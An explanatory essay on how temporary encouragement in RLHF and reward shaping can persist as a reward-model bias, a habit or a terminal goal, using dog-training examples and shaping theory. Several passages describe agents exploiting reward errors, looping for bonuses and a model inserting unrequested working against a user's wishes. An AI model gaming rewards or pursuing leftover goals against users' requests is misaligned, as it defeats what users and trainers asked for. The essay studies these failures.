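# Why temporary encouragement in human feedback becomes a permanent learned goal

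## How human feedback trains an agent, and where temporary encouragement can persist

A dog owner wants her dog to walk home by itself from the far end of a field. At first she praises every step it takes towards the house. She expects to stop praising each step once the dog makes the trip reliably, because the praise is only meant to get it started. But the dog can't tell that this praise is temporary, since "good dog" for a step towards the house sounds the same as "good dog" for getting home.

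People who train computer systems with human feedback often reward a system for trying, for getting closer or for using a new skill, and plan to stop once the system has learned the skill. The system may go on treating the encouraged behaviour as valuable after its trainers have stopped caring about it. Whether this can happen, and how, depends on how feedback shapes the system's behaviour.

### Reward, policy and the discounting of later rewards

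Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The agent's current way of choosing actions is its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates both terms with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. The thermostat learns this rule without anyone programming it, because following the rule earns more reward.

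An agent needs a way to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. The standard method is a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a 10-point biscuit at the door, ten steps away, counts for about 3.5 points now. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.01 points, and praise for the next step matters far more than the biscuit.

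A reward given only for the final result, like that biscuit, is an outcome reward. A bonus is extra reward for an intermediate behaviour, added to speed up learning. Feedback along the way is attractive because, as The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* points out, a human trainer can respond at once and often, while the result of a game of chess or Go arrives only at the end. Trainers also don't have to be good at the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare them to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete even though the coach could never match the athlete's performance.

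### From human judgements to a trained policy

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent and scores each action. That is impractical for a language model, which may produce a huge number of responses during training, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. Lambert describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers train the reward model on their choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

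Human judgement becomes a number in the middle step. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores count, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score depends only on the text prompt (the request that the language model received) and the response, so the formula doesn't include how capable the learner was when someone made the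 comparison.

Unlike the thermostat, RLHF usually treats the whole response as a single action with a single score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. Developers therefore usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting. So encouragement is more likely to be a higher score for certain features of a finished response, and seldom praise for individual steps. Longer tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps before it receives a reward, are closer to the dog in the field.

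Developers also limit how far the policy moves from the model it started from, commonly by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance. They do this because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained too hard to raise its scores can get worse by other measures.

### How developers do this in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But developers tend to use a program when one can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the examples of a maths answer that matches the known solution and code that passes its tests. Such a check costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time. A learned reward model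 is an approximation, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked against an answer key. For these tasks, developers increasingly use another language model as the grader, often with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, the grader assesses each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. This method depends heavily on the grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between the older methods: preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

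Large training runs mix these methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a language model with fixed rules, learned reward models and language-model graders. It describes the learned reward models as steady but easier to exploit, and the graders as harder to exploit but noisier. The training also includes answers by human experts as examples of good style, because training on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that uses automatic checks where it can. Elsewhere, a grader compares each response with a fixed reference answer. The grader was trained on a curated set of preference pairs, so its scores still depend on earlier preferences, whether those came from people or models.

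Encouragement could enter through any of these channels. A rater might favour a failed attempt that shows promise over one that doesn't. A rubric might include a line such as "shows its working", or a developer might add a small bonus for longer reasoning while a model is still learning to reason.

### Encouragement and evaluation

Encouragement here means positive feedback for effort, progress or a stepping stone, which the teacher means to stop later. Evaluation means feedback on how good a behaviour is by the final standard, whatever the learner's stage. Suppose the dog comes home by way of the flower beds. By the final standard this is a mediocre walk. For a dog that yesterday refused to leave the field, it is a triumph. (Researchers often use "evaluative feedback" for any signal of good or bad, so in their papers the phrase can cover both.)

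*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical account of feedback that changes with the learner's progress. It uses the advantage of an action, which is the total reward expected after taking that action minus the total expected from the current policy in the same situation. Suppose staying in the field is worth 0, the flower-bed route 6 and the straight path 10. If the dog always stays put, the flower-bed route has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6, and the trainer praises it warmly. If the dog already takes that route every day, the advantage is 6 − 6 = 0, and the praise tapers off. Once the dog has learned the straight path, the advantage is 6 − 10 = −4, and the trainer scolds the dog for taking the flower-bed route. An evaluation that didn't depend on the dog's current policy would be 6 in all three cases.

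Feedback is policy-dependent when its sign or size depends on how well the learner was already doing. Encouragement is often policy-dependent, but the advantage doesn't capture all of it, because a kind teacher may also praise an effort that achieved nothing.

MacGlashan and colleagues prefer to treat human feedback as a comment on the agent's behaviour rather than as a quantity to maximise. An agent that maximises total praise may learn to step away from the house and return repeatedly because it is praised for each return, a loop known as a positive cycle. In their algorithm, each comment makes the action it follows more or less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

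### Terms from behaviour analysis

Behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences change behaviour, has several terms for describing temporary reward. Reinforcement means strengthening a behaviour through what follows it. Extinction means that a behaviour declines after its reward stops. A teaching prompt is a cue or physical help that gets the learner to respond correctly, such as pointing at the house or gently tugging the lead. Teachers usually fade the prompt, which means they remove it gradually. This kind of prompt is unrelated to the text a user types into a chatbot.

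"Shaping" is even easier to misread, because both fields use the word. To a behaviour analyst, it means rewarding rough versions of a behaviour at first, then only closer ones. For example, a dog that earned a biscuit on Monday for facing the house has to walk ten paces to earn one on Tuesday. In machine learning, shaping usually means adding a bonus to the reward so that the agent learns faster, and the bonus may stay in place throughout training. Behaviour analysts therefore have to stop rewarding early attempts as part of shaping, while in machine learning this step is optional. Papers on language models also use the word more loosely, for any decision about what to reward and how much.

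### Where encouragement can persist

Suppose a language model early in training answers maths problems with bare guesses. When its raters compare two wrong answers, they prefer the one that shows some working, because that is a step towards solving the problems. Later the model gets the answers right, most users find the working tedious, and the raters would no longer prefer answers that include it. The earlier encouragement could still persist in the reward model, in the policy's learned behaviour, or in a goal that the system pursues.

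Temporary encouragement can persist first in the reward model. If the developers fitted it to the early comparisons and then stopped updating it, it still gives higher scores to visible working after the raters have changed their minds. The policy is trained on those scores, not directly on the raters' judgments, so it is still rewarded for showing its working.

How likely temporary encouragement is to persist depends on how often developers collect new judgements. In the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which Lambert treats as the primary reference for RLHF, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI trained the reward model first and then optimised the policy against it. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the full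 details, so outsiders can't tell how old the judgements behind a given reward are.

The policy can also keep a behaviour out of habit after the reward for it has gone, meaning that the situation triggers the behaviour whatever its result is now worth. Deleting "shows its working" from a rubric stops the reward but doesn't by itself discourage the behaviour. For tasks with many steps, *GLM-5* has the model attempt the same problem several times and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. If attempts with and without the working now score equally well, this comparison doesn't train the model to drop it.

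Other parts of training might even protect the habit. The penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages dropping a habit that the starting model already had. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, the model learns to match versions of itself from earlier stages to recover skills it has since lost, and an unwanted habit could presumably return the same way. These are inferences from how the methods work, and how often this happens remains an open question here. After release, a language model typically receives no reward in ordinary use, so the habit can't slowly fade the way an ignored dog's might.

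The remaining possibility is that the system comes to pursue the encouraged behaviour as a terminal goal, which means pursuing it for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If the dog walks to the house only because its dinner is there, it will go to the shed once it has learned that the bowl is now there. If reaching the house has become a terminal goal, the dog will still head for the house, and if the gate is shut it will look for a gap in the hedge. A dog with only a habit would also set off towards the house, but it would be more likely to stop at the gate. A language model for which showing its working is a terminal goal might slip the working into the comments when a user asks for code and nothing else.

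This is a much stronger claim than the other two. Reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy, and a behaviour that earned reward does not have to become something the system aims at. Still, developers do hope to instil something like values through training. Anthropic describes the purpose of its later training stages as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution. But a means and a terminal goal can look identical throughout training. While showing the working leads to right answers and also earns praise, a model that shows it to get the answer right and one that shows it for its own sake may write the same responses and collect the same reward. The two models can't be told apart by their scores until the working stops being useful, which is when the trainers expected it to fade.

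## Theory: how a bonus for progress changes what is optimal, and what removing it does

While a bonus is in force, repeating the encouraged behaviour may be the best way to earn reward. If so, a learner that keeps repeating it is responding correctly to trainers who reward the wrong thing. This is a different problem from a behaviour that persists after its reward ends, and it comes first because it determines what the learner has to unlearn.

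### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. A beginner that can barely balance seldom reaches a distant goal by luck, so a bonus for riding towards it could help. In their first experiments they gave the agent this bonus but "did not punish it for driving away" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

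The bicycle was in a positive cycle, like the dog that keeps leaving the house to be praised for coming back. In a positive cycle, the learner returns to its start with a net gain in reward. Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of squares. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A lap of one step forward and one step back therefore gains 2 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, enough laps will earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

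### When looping beats finishing

A positive cycle doesn't always win, though. Suppose the dog from the field is one step from the back door. Going in is worth 5 and ends the walk. The dog can also step back, which earns nothing, and then step forward again for a bonus of 1, and it can do this forever. The loop is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, this comes to 4.74, and the dog does better by going in. At 0.95 it comes to 9.74, and the dog does better by staying outside. The better choice switches at a γ of about 0.905. The owner praises the dog in the same way in both cases, and only the weight given to later rewards differs.

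So a bonus that is harmless for a short-sighted learner can keep a more far-sighted one looping. This is a problem for language models, because their developers usually don't discount future reward at all. Limiting the number of steps caps the reward from looping but doesn't remove the incentive to loop. If the walk may last at most 21 steps and nothing is discounted, the dog's best plan is to loop ten times and go in on the last step, for a total reward of 15. An owner who recorded only whether the dog got home would see a perfect success rate and miss the looping.

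Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and delayed endings. They asked a language model to write bonuses for agents learning small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One common fault was what they call reward flooding. They treat high total reward with a success rate below 20% as a warning sign that bonuses are piling up without the task getting done.

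Their results also show why people use bonuses anyway. On one key-and-door puzzle, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without a bonus and 97.6% of the time with bonuses that the language model had revised after seeing diagnostics. But on a puzzle that involved avoiding lava, agents did worse with the language model's first attempt at a bonus (38%) than with none (64%), although success varied a lot between runs.

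### A bonus that takes back what it gives

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough measure of how close the learner is to finishing. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

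F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving closer to the goal earns roughly the rise in potential, and moving away loses roughly the same amount. In Klassen's row of squares, the potential rises by 3 with each square, so a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3. These cancel over a lap, leaving a total reward of −2 from the penalty for the two steps.

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

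[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on what the learner does, so the bonuses change the total for every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which ones are nearly as good as the best.

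Now suppose the potential is 1 when the dog is one step from the door and 0 everywhere else, including indoors, with γ at 0.95. Going in is worth 5 + 0.95 × 0 − 1 = 4. Stepping back gives −1, and stepping forward again gives 0.95. Because the 0.95 arrives one step later, it is discounted, so each lap loses a little under 0.1 and looping forever is worth exactly −1. Going in is therefore worth 5 more than looping, the same difference as with no bonus, when going in is worth 5 and looping is worth 0.

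Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing else about the task, no other form of added bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, as the simple bonus was for the dog at a discount of 0.9.

Many agents keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner paid potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonus but whose Q-values start out higher by the potential. The encouragement acts as an optimistic first guess that experience then corrects, which is very close to what a teacher wants from temporary praise. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says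 that the proof covers learners that store a separate estimate for each situation and action, and cautions against assuming that it carries over to any neural network.

The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but not that the learner will find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that how much the bonus helps depends on the learner's initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to every potential can also change how well the bonus works in practice, though in theory it shouldn't matter. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a later paper on robot tasks, Müller and Kudenko (2026) set the reward for reaching the goal at 1 and kept the potential below 0.9, so that finishing always earned a positive reward. If the dog's potential by the door were 6, going in would earn 5 − 6 = −1. Going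 in would still beat looping by 5, but a dog trying the door for the first time would get a negative reward.

### End states and changing potentials

The bonuses cancel only if the last potential drops out, so the potential of an end state has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the dog can also end the walk by lying down in the shed. That earns no reward, but the owner has carelessly given the shed a potential of 10. Entering it from beside the door earns 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, which beats the 4 points for going through the door. If the task never ended, a dog that stayed in the shed would lose 0.5 at every later step, and those losses would wipe out the gain. Because the walk ends in the shed, the dog avoids those losses and keeps the gain.

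The standard remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero, and entering the shed then carries a penalty of 1. The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the task. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) considers a program that steers a language model through a task in a fixed number of steps, and its version of the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the last step.

A trainer who means to phase out a bonus also needs to know whether the potential can change during training. It can, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012. Bahrpeyma sets out the condition: each bonus must use the potential in force when the learner leaves a situation and the one in force when it arrives at the next. If the trainer multiplies the potential by a weight w that falls over time, the bonus at step k is

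F = γw₍ₖ₊₁₎Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

Under this rule, if the owner cuts the weight from 1 to 0 while the dog is standing by the door, the dog's next move must carry a penalty of 1, whichever way it goes. If the owner just stops giving the bonus, the dog keeps what it earned earlier, which gives it a small reason to be near the door when the praise ends. Changing the weight between walks avoids the problem, because every walk ends at a potential of zero. Agents that learn from stored experience need a similar correction, and Müller and Kudenko recalculate every stored bonus when the potential changes.

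A bonus is easier to analyze when its weight falls on a schedule fixed in advance. Teachers more often cut back their praise because the learner has improved, so the bonus depends on the learner's state. Bahrpeyma warns that any guarantee then applies to a much larger problem, which includes the learner's internal state along with the task, and doesn't imply that the best policy for the original task stays the same.

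### Bonuses paid only once

A trainer might try to prevent looping by rewarding each milestone only once. Wang and colleagues agree that this stops the bonus from accumulating, but note that a one-time bonus can still change which path the learner prefers.

Suppose the dog can reach the door in two steps, or in four by way of the garden gate, and the owner gives it a bonus of 1 the first time it passes the gate on each walk. With γ at 0.95, the direct route is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. The gate route earns the bonus on its second step and the 5 points on its fourth, for a total of 0.95 + 4.29 = 5.24. The dog can't collect the bonus twice on one walk, but it should still take the gate route every time. The same is true for any bonus above about 0.49.

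A potential-based version would raise the dog's potential by 1 when it passes the gate and return it to zero at the door. The dog would get its praise at the gate and lose it by the end of the walk. The gate route would be worth 4.29 again, and the direct route would be the better choice.

Yi and Song prove a similar point about language-model agents. Their controller chooses operations such as retrieving information, checking a result, revising a draft and submitting the answer, and a bonus for one of these operations can change the best policy. For example, if submitting a correct answer immediately scores 1, and checking it first earns the same score plus a bonus of 0.1, the best policy includes a useless check. They therefore reward only the quality of the final result, so the controller learns to check only where checking tends to go with better results.

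### What happens when the bonus stops

Once the owner stops praising the dog, the best policy is the one that would have been best without any praise. Going in is worth 5 and looping is worth 0, and the direct route beats the gate by 0.46. Whether the dog adopts this policy depends on how it learns and what it has tried.

Suppose a learner chooses actions by their Q-values, has a discount of 0.95, and is looping when the bonus stops. It already knows that going through the door is worth 5. If each new experience completely replaces the old estimate, the estimated value of the loop falls by about a tenth with every unrewarded lap, and the learner goes round eight more times before going in. If instead it has never tried the door and estimates its value at 0, the estimate for the loop still shrinks but never falls below 0. A learner that always picks the highest estimate will then loop forever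 without reward and never find out that the door is better.

Language-model training usually adjusts the policy directly, and here a lesson can last even when the learner knows about the alternative. Suppose a model answers maths questions either with visible working, with probability p, or without it. A softmax policy keeps a numerical preference for each option and turns these preferences into probabilities. The average push that training gives to the preference for showing the working is

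p(1 − p) × (reward with working − reward without).

If both kinds of answer succeed equally often and nothing else affects the reward, the difference is zero and so is the push. A habit that the bonus raised to p = 0.98 therefore stays there. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, prove a more general version: when a policy puts all its probability on options with the same average reward, the average push is zero. Random noise in the rewards can't be relied on to change the habit either, because the noise in the updates almost vanishes when the policy is nearly certain.

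A small reduction in reward for showing the working changes this, but slowly. If the reduction is 0.01, the push away from showing the working at p = 0.98 is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.0002. At p = 0.5 it would be 0.0025, about 13 times stronger. The push is weaker at p = 0.98 because the model rarely leaves out the working. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, there is an 85% chance that all eight will show the working, and then training has no attempts without it to compare them with.

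The table assumes that every update moves each preference by exactly the average push.

| Starting probability of the habit | Push away from it, at a cost of 0.01 | Updates needed to bring it down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0009 | about 660 |
| 98% | 0.0002 | about 2,800 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | about 51,000 |

By the same arithmetic, a bonus of 1 takes the habit from 50% to 98% in fewer than 30 updates. The model learns the habit about a hundred times faster than it unlearns it, because the bonus was a hundred times larger than the reward the habit loses once the bonus is gone. I expect this difference to be common, because trainers choose bonuses large enough to teach quickly, and the loss that remains afterwards is often small.

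With more than two options, a mediocre habit can even grow stronger for a while. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The push on each option is its probability times its advantage. The 0.9 option starts out five times as likely as the best one, so its push is more than four times as strong, and the policy drifts towards second best. It took over 7,000 updates to escape. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with a bad start spent about 8 million updates near an inferior choice. These examples show how slow unlearning can get, but both are toy problems with deliberately unlucky starting points, so they are weak evidence of how slow it usually is.

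### When withdrawal undoes the lesson

Removing the bonus can undo what the model learned from it only if training continues afterwards. The bonus must also be gone from every source of reward, including any reward model fitted to the old judgements.

The learner also has to try the alternative often enough to find out that it is better. A common way to ensure this is an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. When two options earn equal reward, the bonus pulls them towards 50% each, so it can weaken even a habit that doesn't reduce reward. But it doesn't eliminate the habit. With the bonus at a weight of 0.2, a value used in one of the 2020 simulations, the best policy would still show the working about 49% of the time, even though showing it lowers reward. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that such terms can change which policy is optimal.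 Developers can reduce the weight once the model is trying both options regularly.

Other remedies change the update rather than the reward. Mei and Osband's method gives more weight to rare actions that turn out well and less to rare actions that turn out badly, and it escaped from the same bad start much faster. It still needs one option to be better than the other, because an advantage of zero produces no update.

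The dog's detour delays its dinner, and discounting makes a later dinner worth less. A language model trained without discounting, and rewarded only for correct answers, loses no reward by showing unnecessary working. To discourage the habit, its developers would have to add a penalty, such as one for length, or start preferring answers without the working. The size of the loss of reward also matters, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the 2,800 updates in the table to about 280.

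The penalty for moving away from a starting model can protect a habit or help remove it. If the developers took the starting model from before the bonus, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour, even when the habit doesn't reduce the reward. This follows from the form of the penalty, but real training is more complicated than a choice between two options. A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so training on something unrelated can strengthen or weaken the habit without any reward for it. The experiments in which developers withdrew bonuses from language models are therefore a better guide than this theory to how long such habits last.

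## Theory: what a reward model learns from feedback that followed the learner's progress

In the last section, a designer chose the bonus and could remove it. Human encouragement is harder to remove from a reward model, because developers may fit the model to judgements from many stages of training. The model's score for an answer then depends partly on when the raters saw answers of that kind.

### Feedback measured against the learner's own performance

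The advantage, which came up earlier with the dog's flower-bed route, gives a simple account of why the feedback changes. For an action a in a situation s, it is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the total reward expected after the action, and V(s), the learner's baseline, is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the current policy picks each action.

Suppose a language model can answer a type of maths problem in three ways: a bare guess worth 0, slow trial and error worth 5, or a direct method worth 10. Early in training the model almost always guesses, so the baseline is about 0. Trial and error then gets +5 and the direct method +10. Late in training the model almost always uses the direct method, so the baseline is about 10. The same trial-and-error answer now gets −5, and the direct method gets 0 because the rater expects it.

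The praise for trial and error turns into criticism when the baseline passes 5, for example once the model guesses half the time and uses the direct method the other half. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage changes sign like this whenever there is a best, a middling and a worst action, and people who trained a virtual dog in their study also changed the sign of their feedback. Bahrpeyma likewise describes feedback relative to the learner's competence as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

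This is a sensible way to teach. The best answer gets the highest rating at every stage, so a learner that responds to each rating as it arrives and then discards it will move toward the best answer. Problems arise when developers keep the ratings from every stage and fit one reward model to all of them.

### Pooling early and late ratings

Suppose developers collect 100 ratings for each of the two better kinds of answer, trial-and-error and direct. Most of the trial-and-error answers come from early in training, when the model could rarely do better, and most of the direct answers from late in training.

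| Answer | True value | Early ratings | Late ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 5 | 90 at +5 | 10 at −5 | +4 |
| Direct method | 10 | 10 at +10 | 90 at 0 | +1 |

A reward model that fits numerical ratings by minimising squared error learns the average rating for each kind of answer. It therefore scores trial and error 3 points above the direct method, even though the raters put the direct method 5 points ahead at both stages. A policy trained on those scores would go back to trial and error.

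Each answer's average rating is its true value minus the average baseline when it was rated. Trial and error has a true value of 5. Its baseline was 0 for 90 ratings and 10 for the other 10, which averages to 1, so its average rating is 4. The direct method has a true value of 10 and an average baseline of 9, so its average rating is 1. The better answer scores lower because it was rated against a higher baseline on average. With equal numbers of early and late ratings, the average baseline would be 5 for both answers, and the direct method would correctly score higher, at +5 compared with 0 for trial and error.

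Bare guesses would also score surprisingly well. Nearly all of them come from the early stage, when a guess earns 0, so they average about 0, only one point below the direct method.

Pooling distorts the scores more when the raters' standards move further. If the baseline rises only from 0 to 5, the averages become 4.5 and 5.5, so the direct method still leads, but by 1 point instead of 5. With these numbers of ratings, the order reverses only if the baseline rises by more than 6.25.

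Collecting more ratings corrects the error, but slowly. If the policy goes back to trial and error, the raters come to expect it and rate it 0. If nobody rated the direct method in the meantime, it would take 300 of these ratings to bring the average for trial and error down from +4 to +1, level with the direct method.

### What comparisons cancel

The paired comparisons in RLHF avoid much of this problem. When a rater judges two actions in the same situation at the same moment, both have the same baseline, and it drops out:

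[Q(s,a₁) − V(s)] − [Q(s,a₂) − V(s)] = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂).

The direct method leads by 5 both early in training (10 − 5) and late (0 − (−5)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer it about 99% of the time at either stage, so the number of comparisons from each stage no longer matters. The same reasoning applies to longer stretches of behaviour if both begin in the same situation, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues assume in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

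The baseline doesn't cancel if raters judge each answer by how much it improves on the usual work of the model that wrote it. Suppose a rater compares a trial-and-error answer from an early version of the model with a direct answer from a late version. Trial and error gets +5 for improving on guesswork, and the direct method gets 0 because it is normal for the late version, so the rater prefers trial and error, even though it was only a step toward the direct method.

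Raters might also favour one kind of answer because the learner needs to practise it. This encouragement raises only that answer's score, whereas a baseline lowers both scores equally. Suppose early raters add 6 points to trial and error and late raters add nothing. Early on, trial and error scores 11 against the direct method's 10, and raters prefer it 73% of the time. Later it scores 5 against 10, and they prefer it less than 1% of the time. If 90% of the comparisons are early, trial and error wins about 66% of all comparisons, and a fixed reward model scores it about 0.7 points above the direct method. Even with equal numbers of early and late comparisons, the direct method's lead is only about 0.5 points instead of 5.

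This calculation uses a formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. When raters judge in different states of mind, the reward model fits the average of the preferences they express in each state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis about raters under stress and a way to test it, but they didn't measure any raters. Their mathematical point also applies to encouragement. Random variation between raters averages out as the data grow, but a shift that pushes many judgements in the same direction doesn't, even when the raters work independently.

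In tasks with several steps, the Q-values can also change, because they depend on what the learner does next. Suppose the dog's shortest way home goes through a gate that it hasn't learned to open. Its owner prefers the long way round until the dog can open the gate, and then she prefers the gate. Each comparison is correct when she makes it, but the two contradict each other if nobody recorded what the dog could do at the time.

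Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. An algorithm that assumes all the behaviour came from the best policy will attribute such contradictions to chance in the environment. Their method records which policy produced each stretch of behaviour, and it improved results on simulated robot tasks. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to written reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by imagining how it will continue, so a preference can reverse if the rater expects the model to finish badly. *SP3O* (2026) makes the related assumption that raters need to understand only what happens under the policy they are evaluating.

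Comparisons also have problems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as graders, warns that comparisons can amplify unimportant differences in tone or style. They can also be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores fits all three results.

### Preferences based on regret

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward. This total is called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, which is how much a stretch of behaviour loses compared with the best possible decisions. It is the sum, over every step, of

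V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

where the star marks values under the best policy.

Suppose the dog loses 1 point for every step it takes until it gets home. It loses 2 points whether it takes two steps towards the house or two steps away, so the partial return is the same. The steps towards the house have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the dog loses 2 points taking them and will lose 2 more making up the extra distance. Most people would presumably prefer the steps towards the house, which regret explains and partial return doesn't.

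When Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of routes in a simulated delivery task, regret predicted the choices better than partial return did and led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, which isn't always so for comparisons based on partial return. Their model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when raters lack expertise.

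Each term in the sum is the negative of the optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). In the maths example, the optimal advantages are −10 for a guess, −5 for trial and error and 0 for the direct method, however good the model currently is. Regret is therefore measured against a fixed standard, unlike encouragement, which depends on how the learner currently performs.

Developers may not know that their raters are responding to regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that if an algorithm learns the exact optimal advantage and then treats it as ordinary reward, the best policies stay the same. The best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of 0, and every worse action has less. Whatever the discount factor, the highest total a learner can earn from any situation is therefore 0, and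 it earns that only by always choosing a best action. Using the optimal advantage as reward is also a case of the potential-based shaping described earlier, with V*(s) as the potential.

### Loops in the learned values

In practice a reward model only approximates the optimal advantage, and comparisons between stretches of equal length don't fix its zero point, because a model that adds 1.5 points to every step fits them equally well. In the dog's task, a step towards the house should score 0 and a step away −2, so stepping away and back should total −2. With the extra 1.5 points per step, it totals +1. The developers couldn't detect this positive cycle from the comparisons.

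Knox and colleagues predicted that these loops would determine whether the mistake did any harm. If any loop's learned values add up to more than zero, a learner that maximises the undiscounted total will never finish the task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it will always finish, even when it would do better to carry on. To test this, they ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid worlds, using 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons between stretches of one or two steps, with and without noise in the preferences. In each trial they compared a learner that treated the values as reward with one that picked the highest-valued action at each step.

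The two learners performed differently in only 75 trials, so treating the values as reward made no difference in 93% of the trials. Of the 75 differences, 73 went as predicted, and in the other two trials both learners were close to the best possible performance. However, a program generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the experiment tests the algorithm and provides little evidence about how human raters behave.

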